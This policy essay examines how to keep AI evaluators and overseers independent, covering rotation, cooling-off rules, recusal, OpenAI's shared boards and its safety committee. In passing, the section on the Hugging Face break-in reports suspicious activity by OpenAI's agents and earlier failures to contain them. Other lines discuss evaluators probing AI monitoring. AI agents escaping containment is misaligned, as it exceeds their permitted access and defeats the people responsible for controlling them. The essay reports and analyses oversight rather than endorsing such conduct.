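An evaluator who starts an assignment with no ties to a developer can form some during it. After a year in the same office, they may be friends with several engineers, one of whom may have suggested that they apply for a job. Rotation, which means replacing the people on an assignment after a set time, limits how close such friendships become. A cooling-off period makes the job less tempting by requiring people to wait a set time before joining an organisation they assessed or one of its competitors.

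Rotation and cooling-off periods address different problems. An evaluator who rotates off evaluating Anthropic after four months could start a job there the next day, and one who has to wait a year before joining Anthropic could still grow too fond of its engineers. Rotation can even make outside jobs more attractive if it takes experienced people off work they enjoy.

A cooling-off period reduces the incentive to please a future employer but doesn't remove it. Suppose an evaluator thinks a mild report would raise their chance of a job offer from the developer by 20 percentage points, and the job would be worth $1 million to them. The expected reward for being mild is then $200,000. If there is only a 40% chance that the developer will still want them after a year's wait, the expected reward falls to $80,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how most of the effect may come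 from doubt about whether the job will still be available.

### Auditors

Under the U.S. Code, an accounting firm may not audit a public company if the lead or reviewing partner has worked on that company's audits in each of the previous five fiscal years. Read literally, this would let a partner return after one year away, but Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) reports that SEC rules require these two partners to stay away from the client for five years. Certain other partners on the team must take two years off after serving for seven, under limits that the SEC (2003) adopted, but junior staff can stay indefinitely.

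The SEC made an exception to its partner rotation rule for small firms, which may have nobody to take over an audit. A firm with fewer than five public audit clients and fewer than ten partners can keep the same partners on an audit, as long as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reviews each affected audit at least once every three years. An AI evaluator with a few developers to assess and a handful of senior researchers may likewise have nobody to take over an assessment.

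The statute on job moves restricts the accounting firm, and the person can take the job immediately. The firm can't do a new audit of a company if the company's chief executive, controller, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the new audit begins. An auditor who takes a more junior post at the client doesn't trigger the rule. Charnock and colleagues instead describe the rule as stopping senior audit staff from taking senior finance jobs at a client within a year.

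The company therefore has to find another auditor and the firm loses a client, which gives both a reason to delay the move.

### Bank examiners

American law restricts where senior bank examiners can work after they leave their posts. Congress added the rule in 2004, after the examiner in charge of Riggs Bank had gone to work for Riggs. Under the U.S. Code, it applies to anyone who was the senior examiner of a particular bank or its holding company for at least two of their last twelve months at a federal banking agency or Federal Reserve bank. For one year after leaving, they may not knowingly accept pay from the bank or holding company they examined as an employee, officer, director or consultant.

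*One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (Federal Register, 2005), the banking agencies' joint rule, applies to few examiners. It covers only those with continuing, broad responsibility for examining an institution. The Federal Reserve's version, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires that this work be a substantial part of the examiner's job and involve routine contact with the institution's staff. The ban extends to related companies, so the senior examiner of a holding company cannot join any of the banks it owns during the restricted year.

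The agency must remove offenders from the bank and bar them from the industry for up to five years, seek a fine of up to $250,000, or do both. The head of the agency can waive the ban in individual cases by certifying in writing that doing so wouldn't affect the integrity of supervision.

An examiner can avoid the rule by moving to a different bank's team more than ten months before resigning. The rule also doesn't stop an examiner from joining a rival of the bank they examined. Congress was worried that examiners would be lenient towards a future employer, and an examiner has little reason to be lenient towards one bank to please another.

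### Resident nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. An older edition of the NRC inspection manual limited all resident inspectors to seven years at one site. Those who performed acceptably could serve at any number of sites and remain resident inspectors indefinitely. The seven-year limit was meant to stop inspectors from becoming too attached to one plant, while the next plant could still benefit from their experience.

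Under the 2019 edition of the manual for nuclear fuel facilities (NRC, 2019), inspectors who were due to move in winter or early spring could stay until summer if the regional administrator agreed, presumably so that their children could finish the school year.

In September 2025 the commissioners approved a proposal to raise the seven-year limit to ten years because of "continued difficulty" in filling posts, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025). They also told staff to assess later how well the change had worked. A staff paper by the NRC (1997) had already found that resident inspectors were less experienced on average than before, and that turnover had risen in each of the previous four years. The commissioners had asked for advice on balancing objectivity against continuity. Their 2025 decision was a response to a shortage of inspectors, so it isn't evidence that inspectors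 remain objective for ten years.

The NRC also has safeguards for inspectors who stay at a site. At fuel facilities, the NRC (2026) requires resident inspectors to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, which lets them compare the practices they are used to with those elsewhere. New inspectors typically overlap with the outgoing ones for about three months. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* makes managers responsible for overseeing inspections on site, partly to keep inspectors objective.

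| Who | Longest stay | Afterwards | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead and reviewing audit partners | 5 years | 5 years away from the client | Some small firms |
| Auditors who take a client's top executive or finance jobs | Not applicable | Their old firm can't audit the client if they worked on its audit in the previous year | Less senior jobs |
| Senior bank examiners | Not set by this law | 1 year before working for the bank | Written waiver from the head of the agency |
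| Resident nuclear inspectors | 7 years, with 10 approved in 2025 | Can move to another site | Short extensions with approval |

### Does rotation improve judgement?

Most of the evidence on rotation comes from auditing, and it is mixed. Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, studied Australian companies before rotation was compulsory there. Audit partners who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might not survive. But long service had no clear link with unusual accounting adjustments, a common sign that managers are making profits look better than they are.

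Rotation may also work by making people expect a successor. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found that Chinese auditors required more corrections to companies' accounts in both the old partner's last year and the new partner's first year. A fresh view of the client can't explain the increase in the last year, when the old partner knew the client best. More likely, the partner knew somebody else would soon be looking at the same accounts.

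American results are weaker. In *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) found no change in how often companies misstated their accounts after a new partner arrived, though companies discovered and announced more past misstatements. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used data from the audit regulator in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* and found, on average, no decline in audit quality as partners approached the end of their term and little benefit from a fresh look afterwards. Audit hours fell over a partner's term while fees rose, which suggests that a new partner needs extra hours to learn the client's business.

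Gipper and colleagues' study is the best guide to the American system, but American audit partners have to leave a client after five years. The study can't show what would happen if they stayed for fifteen, so it is weak evidence against having any limit.

Rotating partners also leaves the audit firm in place, with the same interest in keeping the client. Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor who worked with two colleagues to compare partner and firm rotation, sees little to gain from rotating whole firms instead, according to Treasury & Risk. Gujarat's experience with pollution auditors gives his view some support, because the state's three-year limit on audit firms did little good while each plant could choose and pay the next firm.

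American banking provides a better test of rotating organisations, because the law makes federal and state examiners take turns at some banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Neither side chose when its turn came, so the gap reflects the examiners rather than the banks. The study traced the gap mainly to how much weight each agency gave to local economic conditions, and found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient in the hope of banking jobs. Rotation is valuable here because it shows that the two agencies apply different standards, and readers might learn something similar about METR and Apollo Research if they took turns examining the same part of OpenAI.

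None of this evidence establishes the right number of months for an AI evaluator. A five-year limit would have no effect on assignments that last a few months. Forensic experts started leaning towards one side after only 15 minutes with a lawyer, so rotation can't prevent that kind of loyalty, though it may stop it from growing. The Chinese result is probably the most useful for AI, because an evaluator who knows that a colleague will retest the same monitor in four months has a good reason not to overlook its faults.

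### Does a future job soften the assessment?

The evidence on how future jobs affect evaluators' judgement seems contradictory at first. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examined analysts who left credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, to work for companies they had rated. It compared the analysts' ratings of their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, and market measures of the companies' credit quality suggested that these ratings had become less informative.

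In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2020) studied analysts who rated securities made from bundled loans and could hope for jobs at the investment banks that sold such securities. She found that the banks were more likely to hire the more accurate analysts, and that analysts became more accurate when their prospects of a bank job improved. Analysts can impress future employers by doing their current work well.

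Government lawyers seem to respond to their job prospects in a similar way. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) covers 336 SEC lawyers and 284 civil cases. The evidence mostly fitted the idea that lawyers build a reputation by being tough and skilful, rather than the idea that the prospect of private work weakens enforcement because lawyers go easy on defendants to please the law firms they hope to join.

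Both sets of results could be true. Cornaggia and colleagues found no sign that departing analysts inflated the ratings of other companies, so the bias appears to be limited to the company about to hire them. The prospect of a good job in the industry may improve people's work, even if the prospect of a job at one company makes them lenient towards it.

The prospect of a job at an AI developer probably affects evaluators in two ways. A METR researcher who finds a serious hole in Anthropic's monitoring has shown a skill that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google want to hire, which is a reason to work hard. But a researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic next may go easy on it. A cooling-off period that covers only the developer under assessment would weaken the harmful incentive and leave most of the useful one. Extending it to every competitor would weaken both, so the main reason to do so would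 have to be protecting secrets.

Cornaggia and colleagues measured bias in the period before analysts left, when some of them were presumably already in job talks. A rule that takes people off the assignment as soon as such talks begin would deal with part of this problem and harm their careers much less than a cooling-off period would. But it would not cover staff who hope to work for the developer and have not yet said so. Cooling-off periods are meant to reduce the influence of those hopes.

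### Proposals for AI evaluators, and rules in force

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI, suggested in September 2026 that evaluators could rotate between successive reviews, or wait before joining a developer they had assessed or one of its competitors. They don't specify how often evaluators should rotate or how long they should wait. They cite nuclear power, banking and auditing as precedents, although the banking and auditing laws don't stop anyone from joining a competitor.

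*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods in both directions, so people who leave a developer would also have to wait before auditing one. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper. This suggests some support for such limits among the people they would apply to, though not every author endorses every claim in the paper.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to both measures. Rotation breaks continuity, because each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems, and it only works if the evaluator has enough people. Cooling-off periods restrict careers and could make recruitment harder. The paper's proposal for rotation is also in tension with its proposal that evaluators be present continuously. Continuous presence is meant partly to let evaluators build up knowledge of one developer's systems, and some of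 that knowledge is lost with each rotation.

Replacing a few people at a time would ease this tension. If a team of six replaced one member every two months, each person would stay for a year, and five of the six would always have at least two months on the team. Replacing all six at once would give a fresher view, but the new team would have nobody to ask why the old one had dropped a line of inquiry.

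Charnock et al. suggest that when evaluators can't rotate, colleagues who aren't embedded should periodically review their findings. This resembles the SEC's exception for small firms, but a regulator reviews those firms' audits, whereas an evaluator's colleagues share its wish to be invited back. They also see only what the embedded team brings them, so they can question a reassuring conclusion in a draft but can't notice a system that nobody tested. The review would be more useful if they could see the team's raw notes and list of abandoned questions, and spend a day or two on site. The developer would have to agree to this in advance, because METR's information barrier currently keeps other colleagues away from the embedded team's work at Anthropic.

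No AI evaluator appears to have published a limit on how long its staff may assess one developer, or a fixed period they must wait before joining one. OpenAI does include cooling-off periods in the protocols for its embedded assessments. A developer has more reason to make evaluators wait before joining its rivals than before joining the developer itself, so evaluators and their funders may have to ask for a wait before staff can join a developer they have assessed.

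Government institutes have general rules on leaving public service, which nobody wrote with AI evaluation in mind:

- Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute are civil servants. Some civil servants need permission for outside jobs for up to two years after they leave.
- Staff at the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, must report new jobs for two years. The Commission can forbid a job, or attach conditions, if it relates to work the person did in their last three years and could conflict with the Commission's interests.
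- Federal employees at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation may never represent a new employer to the government on specific matters they worked on, but this doesn't stop them from taking the job.

These rules deal with departures, not with how long someone can go on assessing the same developer.

Private evaluators face a legal obstacle to cooling-off periods that governments mostly don't. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in California, where section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code voids most contracts that restrict where people work after leaving a job. A promise by a METR researcher not to join OpenAI for a year might therefore be unenforceable. One solution is to keep departing staff on the payroll, doing other work, until the cooling-off period ends. If three people left in a year and each cost $300,000, the total would be $900,000. METR could probably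 afford that from the $71 million it has raised, but a smaller evaluator could not.

Another solution, based on the audit rule, is to make the organisations bear the consequences of a move. If a developer hired someone who had assessed it within the past year, a different team would have to recheck that person's work at the developer's expense, and the evaluator would publicly disclose the move. Disqualifying the whole evaluator, as the audit rule does, would be unwise because a developer could then get rid of a troublesome evaluator by hiring one of its staff. A lawyer would need to check any such agreement, since promises between organisations about hiring can break competition law.

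Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators under strong restrictions could threaten trade secrets less than a developer's own employees, who may be able to go straight to a competitor. If Anthropic's engineers can join OpenAI without a waiting period, it is hard to see why an evaluator who saw a small part of Anthropic's systems for four months should have to wait two years.

### How many people rotation needs

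A simple calculation illustrates how much a break between assignments adds to the number of evaluators needed. Suppose four developers each host six evaluators at all times, so 24 people are embedded at any moment. Each assignment lasts four months, about as long as Apollo Research's at OpenAI, and the evaluator then goes *T* months without embedded work.

Each person is then embedded for four months out of every 4 + *T*. To keep 24 people in place, the pool must be:

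24 × (4 + *T*) / 4

With a gap of four months, everyone is embedded half the time and the pool has to be 48. With a gap of twelve months, everyone is embedded a quarter of the time and the pool has to be 96. If assignments last *L* months instead of four, the formula becomes 24 × (*L* + *T*) / *L*, and longer assignments reduce the number considerably:

| Gap after each assignment | Pool with 4-month assignments | Pool with 12-month assignments |
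|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 |
| 4 months | 48 | 32 |
| 12 months | 96 | 48 |

Handovers increase the size of the pool needed. Suppose each new evaluator overlaps with the old one for a month, during which the two together fill one place. With four-month assignments and four-month gaps, the pool rises from 48 to 64, because each assignment provides only three months of cover. With twelve-month assignments, it rises from 32 to about 35. Three-month handovers are practical for the NRC because its inspectors stay for years.

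Rotation doesn't strictly need a gap between assignments. Four teams of six could rotate through the four developers, spending four months at each, so that every team would be away from a given developer for a year before returning. This would do a lot to limit familiarity and would need only 24 people. But it would also send people straight from Anthropic's offices to OpenAI's, which is what developers fear most. The extra 24 or 72 people that a gap requires would mostly serve to protect developers' secrets, so developers have good reason to help pay for them, ideally through a common fund.

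A gap that applied only to moves between competitors would be less burdensome, but people would keep returning to the same developer. One compromise is to require a gap of about four months before embedded work at a rival, and let the developer under assessment waive it for people who saw nothing sensitive. The evaluator should publish how many waivers it receives, since a developer might grant them more readily to people it likes.

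### What to do in the gap

People between embedded assignments could do some of the research and pre-release testing that embedded assessments would otherwise displace. If an evaluator already needs as many people for other work as it does for embedded teams, it can easily fill a four-month gap. A twelve-month gap is harder to fill because 72 of the 96 people would be off embedded work at any moment, and the evaluator would have to find other useful work for them.

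Some tasks suit people who have just finished working in a developer's offices. They can complete the public report, train newcomers, and turn the attacks they used into general tests that contain none of the developer's secrets. They can also review the findings of the team that replaced them. They know the systems, have already seen the developer's sensitive material, and no longer spend every day with its engineers. However, they may be slow to accept that they missed something, so they shouldn't be the only reviewers.

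Some work would defeat the purpose of a cooling-off period. Testing a rival's unreleased model would give the evaluator access to another developer's confidential information, and paid advice to the developer they have just assessed would create a new conflict of interest. Work on publicly available models is safer, as is a few months at a government institute, provided the institute doesn't immediately assign them to the same developer.

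People on a break from embedded work could also form a reserve for emergencies such as the Hugging Face break-in, after which METR and Redwood sent only three investigators to OpenAI. A pool of 48 would have 24 people off embedded work at any time, and several of them would probably have recent experience of the developer concerned. Calling them back would interrupt their break, but this seems reasonable for a week or two after a serious incident, as long as somebody without recent ties to the developer leads the investigation.

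## Recusal when one person holds two posts

A cooling-off period puts time between two jobs, but some people hold both at once. The usual safeguard for them is recusal, which means standing aside from matters in which they have a conflict of interest. Recusal works well when the conflict concerns a single contract or investigation, but it is of little use when the conflict is constant, as it is at OpenAI, where nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company it controls.

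### How to stand aside from a matter

A board or agency should describe in advance the matters that trigger a recusal. "Any contract with a company in which a director owns shares" is a better trigger than "anything that might affect a director's judgement", because a secretary can check an agenda against it.

Around the end of 2025, for example, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades OpenAI's conduct, evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company showed that two of its directors, Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes in Cerebras. Under the trigger above, both would report their stakes, and the directors without one would decide, with a lawyer's advice, whether to exclude them. A civil servant would take the same question to the agency's ethics officials. Anyone waiting for a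 decision should stay out of the matter, because excluding them later would not make them forget confidential information, such as a price, that they had already seen.

The board's secretary then stops sending the two directors papers on the contract, including drafts and message threads, and the two directors leave the room before the discussion starts. Abstaining from the vote isn't enough, as an American takeover from 1978 shows. The conglomerate Signal owned just over half of the industrial company UOP and offered $21 a share for the rest. Two people who sat on both boards had used UOP's information to write a study for Signal, in which they concluded that even $24 would be a good price for Signal to pay. UOP's other directors never saw the study. Signal's people on the UOP board attended part of the meeting where the board approved the offer and then abstained, but the minutes recorded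 that they would have voted yes.

In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court found that UOP's merger with its majority shareholder was unfair to the other shareholders. It held that directors of two companies owe full loyalty to both, and must weigh both companies' interests unless they stay out of the matter completely or an independent group negotiates.

When someone recuses themselves, somebody else has to decide. OpenAI's company board had seven directors at the time of the Cerebras contract, so five could have decided without Altman and D'Angelo. An executive who stands aside should hand the matter to somebody who doesn't report to them, because a deputy usually knows what the boss wants.

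The record should give the tie, the date, the papers withheld, the person who took over and the event that ends the recusal. It should also include mistakes, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong list. The board could publish most of this without revealing commercial terms. Readers could then see how often directors stood aside, and whether anyone with a disclosed tie never stood aside.

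### When the conflict covers most of the job

A committee member can miss two of 40 decisions a year through recusal and still do the job, but a member who misses 30 is mostly occupying a seat that someone else could fill.

American ethics rules for federal employees recognise this limit. An employee can't take an outside post if it would disqualify them from matters so central to their official duties that their ability to do the job would be materially impaired. The rule doesn't set a percentage of matters an employee may miss, and it would be hard to choose one, because missing one major decision can matter more than missing 20 minor ones.

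Recusal is also less effective at limiting a person's influence when it is frequent. Decisions affect each other, so a director who leaves for the discussion of a model's release but returns for the budget can still argue for spending that assumes the release will go ahead. The remaining members may defer to a colleague they know will soon be back. If most of the work raises the same conflict, the person should give up one of the posts, or the organisation should permanently move those decisions to people without that conflict.

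### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a commercial subsidiary in 2019. A restructuring completed on 28 October 2025 turned the nonprofit into the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. At that point, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares, worth about $130 billion. Only the Foundation appoints the Group's directors, and it can also remove them.

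This gives the Foundation a great deal of power, but almost the same people would be on both sides of any dispute. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as virtually identical. The one exception to this overlap in 2025 was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The article also claimed that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman, who runs the company and sits on both boards.

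The main argument against the overlap comes from *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan. The coalition argues that the power to hire and fire the company's directors would be effectively meaningless if directors with two seats put the company first, because they would be supervising themselves. It adds that even well-informed directors acting in good faith would struggle to track which duty they were performing.

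The overlap also creates a self-review threat. In a memorandum with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) listed six steps the company can't take without the Foundation's written approval, including changing its mission and selling material assets. A director with two seats could propose such a step at the company and then approve it at the Foundation. If all nine directors with two seats stood aside, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors would remain, which is normally too few for the board to act. The board could set up a committee of those two to handle dealings with the company, much as the Delaware court suggested in *Weinberger*.

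OpenAI defends the overlap in *Our structure*, saying that having the same directors on both boards helps the mission and commercial success advance together and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, since a separate board would know less about the company, and disagreement between two boards could delay an urgent decision. *Built to benefit everyone* also claims that OpenAI has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. That claim is debatable, because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

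OpenAI accepted a list of conditions so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not challenge its restructuring. The conditions deal with the overlap mainly by giving directors the same duty on both boards. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. A director who follows this rule has no conflicting duties when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and so has no reason to stand aside.

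This is OpenAI's best argument, but it has gaps. The rule doesn't cover other decisions, such as lobbying. Not For Private Gain points out that commercial interests could also conflict with the mission there. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what counts as "safety and security". Having the same duty in both posts also doesn't remove the self-review threat.

Investors also have some power over these directors. Shareholders can remove a company director by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Based on stakes at the time of the restructuring, the Foundation's 26% would not be enough to block a removal, but if it voted against one, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to be in favour. A single investor couldn't remove a director, but a director who stopped a very profitable release might still have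 to worry about being removed.

Even a completely separate Foundation board would have a reason to want the company to grow. Most of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, and it will receive additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias decisions about releasing models. Directors could not avoid this financial conflict by recusing themselves, because it belongs to the Foundation itself.

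### What the attorneys general required

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, to be off the company's board within a year. The chair can attend all the company's board and committee meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. This is a good way to separate the posts while keeping the chair informed. However, someone who regularly hears management's side may come to share its views, even without a vote.

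Directors who sit on both boards must have annual training on the duties they owe in each role. Under California's memorandum, the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training, so an employee of the company helps teach its overseers when to put the Foundation's mission ahead of private interests. The outside lawyers may correct for this, but training can do little about biases that directors don't notice in themselves.

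The company must also lend staff and other resources to the Foundation, free of charge, when the Foundation reasonably asks for them to support its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Nine of the board's members are also responsible for the company's budget, which weakens a formally strong right in practice. Kolter and the other director who serves only the Foundation would be better placed to decide such requests.

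### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require the company to reduce risks, and it can stop a release even if the release meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. In November 2025 its four members were Kolter, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. If nobody has left, three of the five members also sit on the company's board.

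The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed releases on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback when it used its authority.

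This suggests that the committee is more than a formality. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models were delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month halt over a dangerous capability would both count as delays. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee hasn't asked for anything very demanding.

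Not For Private Gain mainly objects that the committee has no visible staff of its own. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote it, said in 80,000 Hours' November 2025 interview *OpenAI* that leaving the work to four volunteer directors would be "a big failure mode". If each of the five current members gave it one day a week, their combined time would equal that of one full-time worker, overseeing a company that trains and tests models around the clock.

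Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported in March that the Foundation had appointed people to run its grant programmes, finances and operations, and was looking for an executive director. By September, Not For Private Gain could still find no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help oversee the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive.

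Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same lawsuit that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked whether the Foundation employed safety researchers, so he may only have meant that the company does the technical work. But his answer left out the Foundation responsibility that the attorneys general had taken most care to protect, which is a strange omission for the Foundation's chair.

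OpenAI has said little about how it will protect the Foundation's independence. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the company did not respond when CalMatters, a California news organisation, asked about other safeguards. Company employees could be giving the committee substantial help that neither OpenAI nor the Foundation has described. Those employees would know the systems well, but they would be checking their colleagues' work and would return to the company afterwards.

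The Foundation could easily afford its own staff. Ten people at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, or 0.5% of the $1 billion it planned to spend in 2026. They could read incident reports between meetings and test whether the company's account of a model is complete.

On 27 June, about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to an evaluation but advised that the evaluation did not have to be stopped. Not For Private Gain says that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about this or about earlier failures to contain the agents. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation. If the committee did know beforehand, it would be overseeing an inquiry into a risk it had failed to stop, and its members would need to stand aside from that part.

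### What has changed since September 2026

When Not For Private Gain published its review in September, OpenAI had not yet named a second director who would serve only the Foundation. The two directors added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Each also runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI, which is another possible conflict of interest.

Christiano's appointment on 9 September filled the gap about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. California's memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director serving only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to doing so. Both phrases suggest that somebody would leave the company's board, which is slightly awkward for OpenAI because it added a new person instead and nobody gave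 up a seat.

Probably no one will sue over that word, since Delaware's version requires only that two directors stay off the company's board. But adding Christiano left nine directors on both boards, whereas eight would have remained on both if one of the ten directors in August had left the company's board instead.

| Condition | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two Foundation directors stay off the company's board | Met in September, when Christiano joined Kolter |
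| Annual training for directors on both boards | Not For Private Gain presumes it happened; no public confirmation |
| The company lends the Foundation staff and resources | Agreement not public; no visible committee staff in September |
| The committee can halt a release | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay |
| Most company directors are independent | Only Altman is an employee; critics question the independence of others |
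| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | No report by September; a year had passed on 28 October |

The first annual report should settle some of these points. OpenAI had not yet published it when Not For Private Gain wrote, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. The coalition wants the report to explain how directors manage their two roles, including specific conflicts and the decisions that followed, and to say whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. It also asks for figures on the committee's resources that readers could compare from year to year.

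OpenAI may choose to reveal much less. The memorandum requires only reports that show the company's progress toward its mission, and the company writes them itself. A nonprofit scholar points out in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* that the board of a public benefit corporation decides what to report about the benefits and harms the company causes. A separate section by Kolter and Christiano, which the company could check for confidential details but not rewrite, would be much more useful than another general statement about the mission.

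### Paul Christiano's two posts

Christiano's government post is senior technical adviser at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says in its announcement that he will recuse himself in that post from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations.

American law probably requires the ban on OpenAI matters. Federal employees commit a crime if they take part in a specific matter that would affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director, unless an exemption or waiver applies. The Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, so a government finding about an OpenAI model could affect the Foundation's finances.

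The ban on all model evaluations goes further and is a sensible addition. Without it, a director on the OpenAI side could help decide how the government tests Claude or Gemini and see the results for unreleased models. Developers might then refuse to share those models with the government. The ban also protects Christiano, since nobody can blame him for a harsh finding about one of OpenAI's rivals.

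But the government loses his help with the work he knows best. The Foundation's announcement says he had worked there on evaluating frontier models, including capabilities that matter to national security, and on reducing the risks. The center has few people to replace him. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it in November as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. Its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), so its independence was already in question.

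How much the center loses from Christiano's recusal depends on what share of his work was evaluation, which neither he nor the center has made public. If evaluation was most of the job, the center would do better to give the post to somebody who can do all of it and consult Christiano occasionally on general questions. If he mainly advised on long-term research, the center may lose very little.

The hardest cases are likely to fall just outside model evaluation. Suppose the center drafts a standard for how developers should monitor their agents, without naming any company. OpenAI would have to change its systems to meet the standard, and Christiano helps oversee those systems. Federal ethics rules can treat a measure aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies as a specific matter, and only a handful of developers work at the frontier. The center should decide in advance whether work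 like this counts as OpenAI-related, and it would be safest to assume it does.

The announcement describes recusal only from his government work and doesn't mention what he will do at OpenAI when the Foundation discusses the government. At OpenAI, he should stand aside from decisions about how the company responds to the center's findings and about any contract with the center. Otherwise he could advise OpenAI on how to deal with his own colleagues.

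Recusal also can't remove what he already knows. If he saw confidential results for Anthropic's or Google's unreleased models, he brought that knowledge to OpenAI's safety committee. Federal law forbids officials from disclosing trade secrets they learn at work, but it can't stop such knowledge from affecting what he considers a normal level of risk. That could make him a better overseer, but the center and OpenAI should still keep a list of the subjects he can't discuss on the committee.

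There is little sign so far that the OpenAI seat has softened Christiano's views. On the day of his appointment, he estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This is some evidence of independence in fact, though people rarely change their views on their first day in a post. Whether he is as blunt after two years of attending the company's board meetings would be better evidence.

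### Safety teams shared by affiliated companies

Joint committees between affiliated AI companies are better documented than shared teams of testers. OpenAI and Microsoft, which held about 27% of OpenAI Group after the restructuring, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board several years ago. Each company needed the board's approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability, including GPT-4. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, who was at OpenAI at the time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for approval.

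A shared team of testers would have a more persistent conflict of interest. The company that sells the model needs to know about faults, while the one that trains it and pays the team may prefer a quick approval. Recusal can't help, because every test raises the same conflict and everyone on the team has it. The seller could reduce the problem by choosing some of the testers and receiving the raw results directly. The team could also divide the work so that those who design a safeguard never certify it.

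Few companies in AI have tried anything like this for long, but aircraft makers have decades of experience with employees who serve two masters.

### Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, doesn't have enough staff to check every part of every new aircraft. It therefore lets some Boeing employees make certain decisions on its behalf. They review designs, watch tests and determine whether a component meets the FAA's rules. The FAA oversees their work and keeps some decisions for itself, but Boeing still pays these employees.

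Boeing employees who do certification work for the FAA can't recuse themselves from decisions that affect Boeing, because they would have nothing left to do. The system relies instead on protecting them from pressure, which hasn't always worked. The FAA appointed them individually until 2009, when Boeing took over choosing and managing them under a broader delegation. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, later obtained by a committee of the House of Representatives, 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

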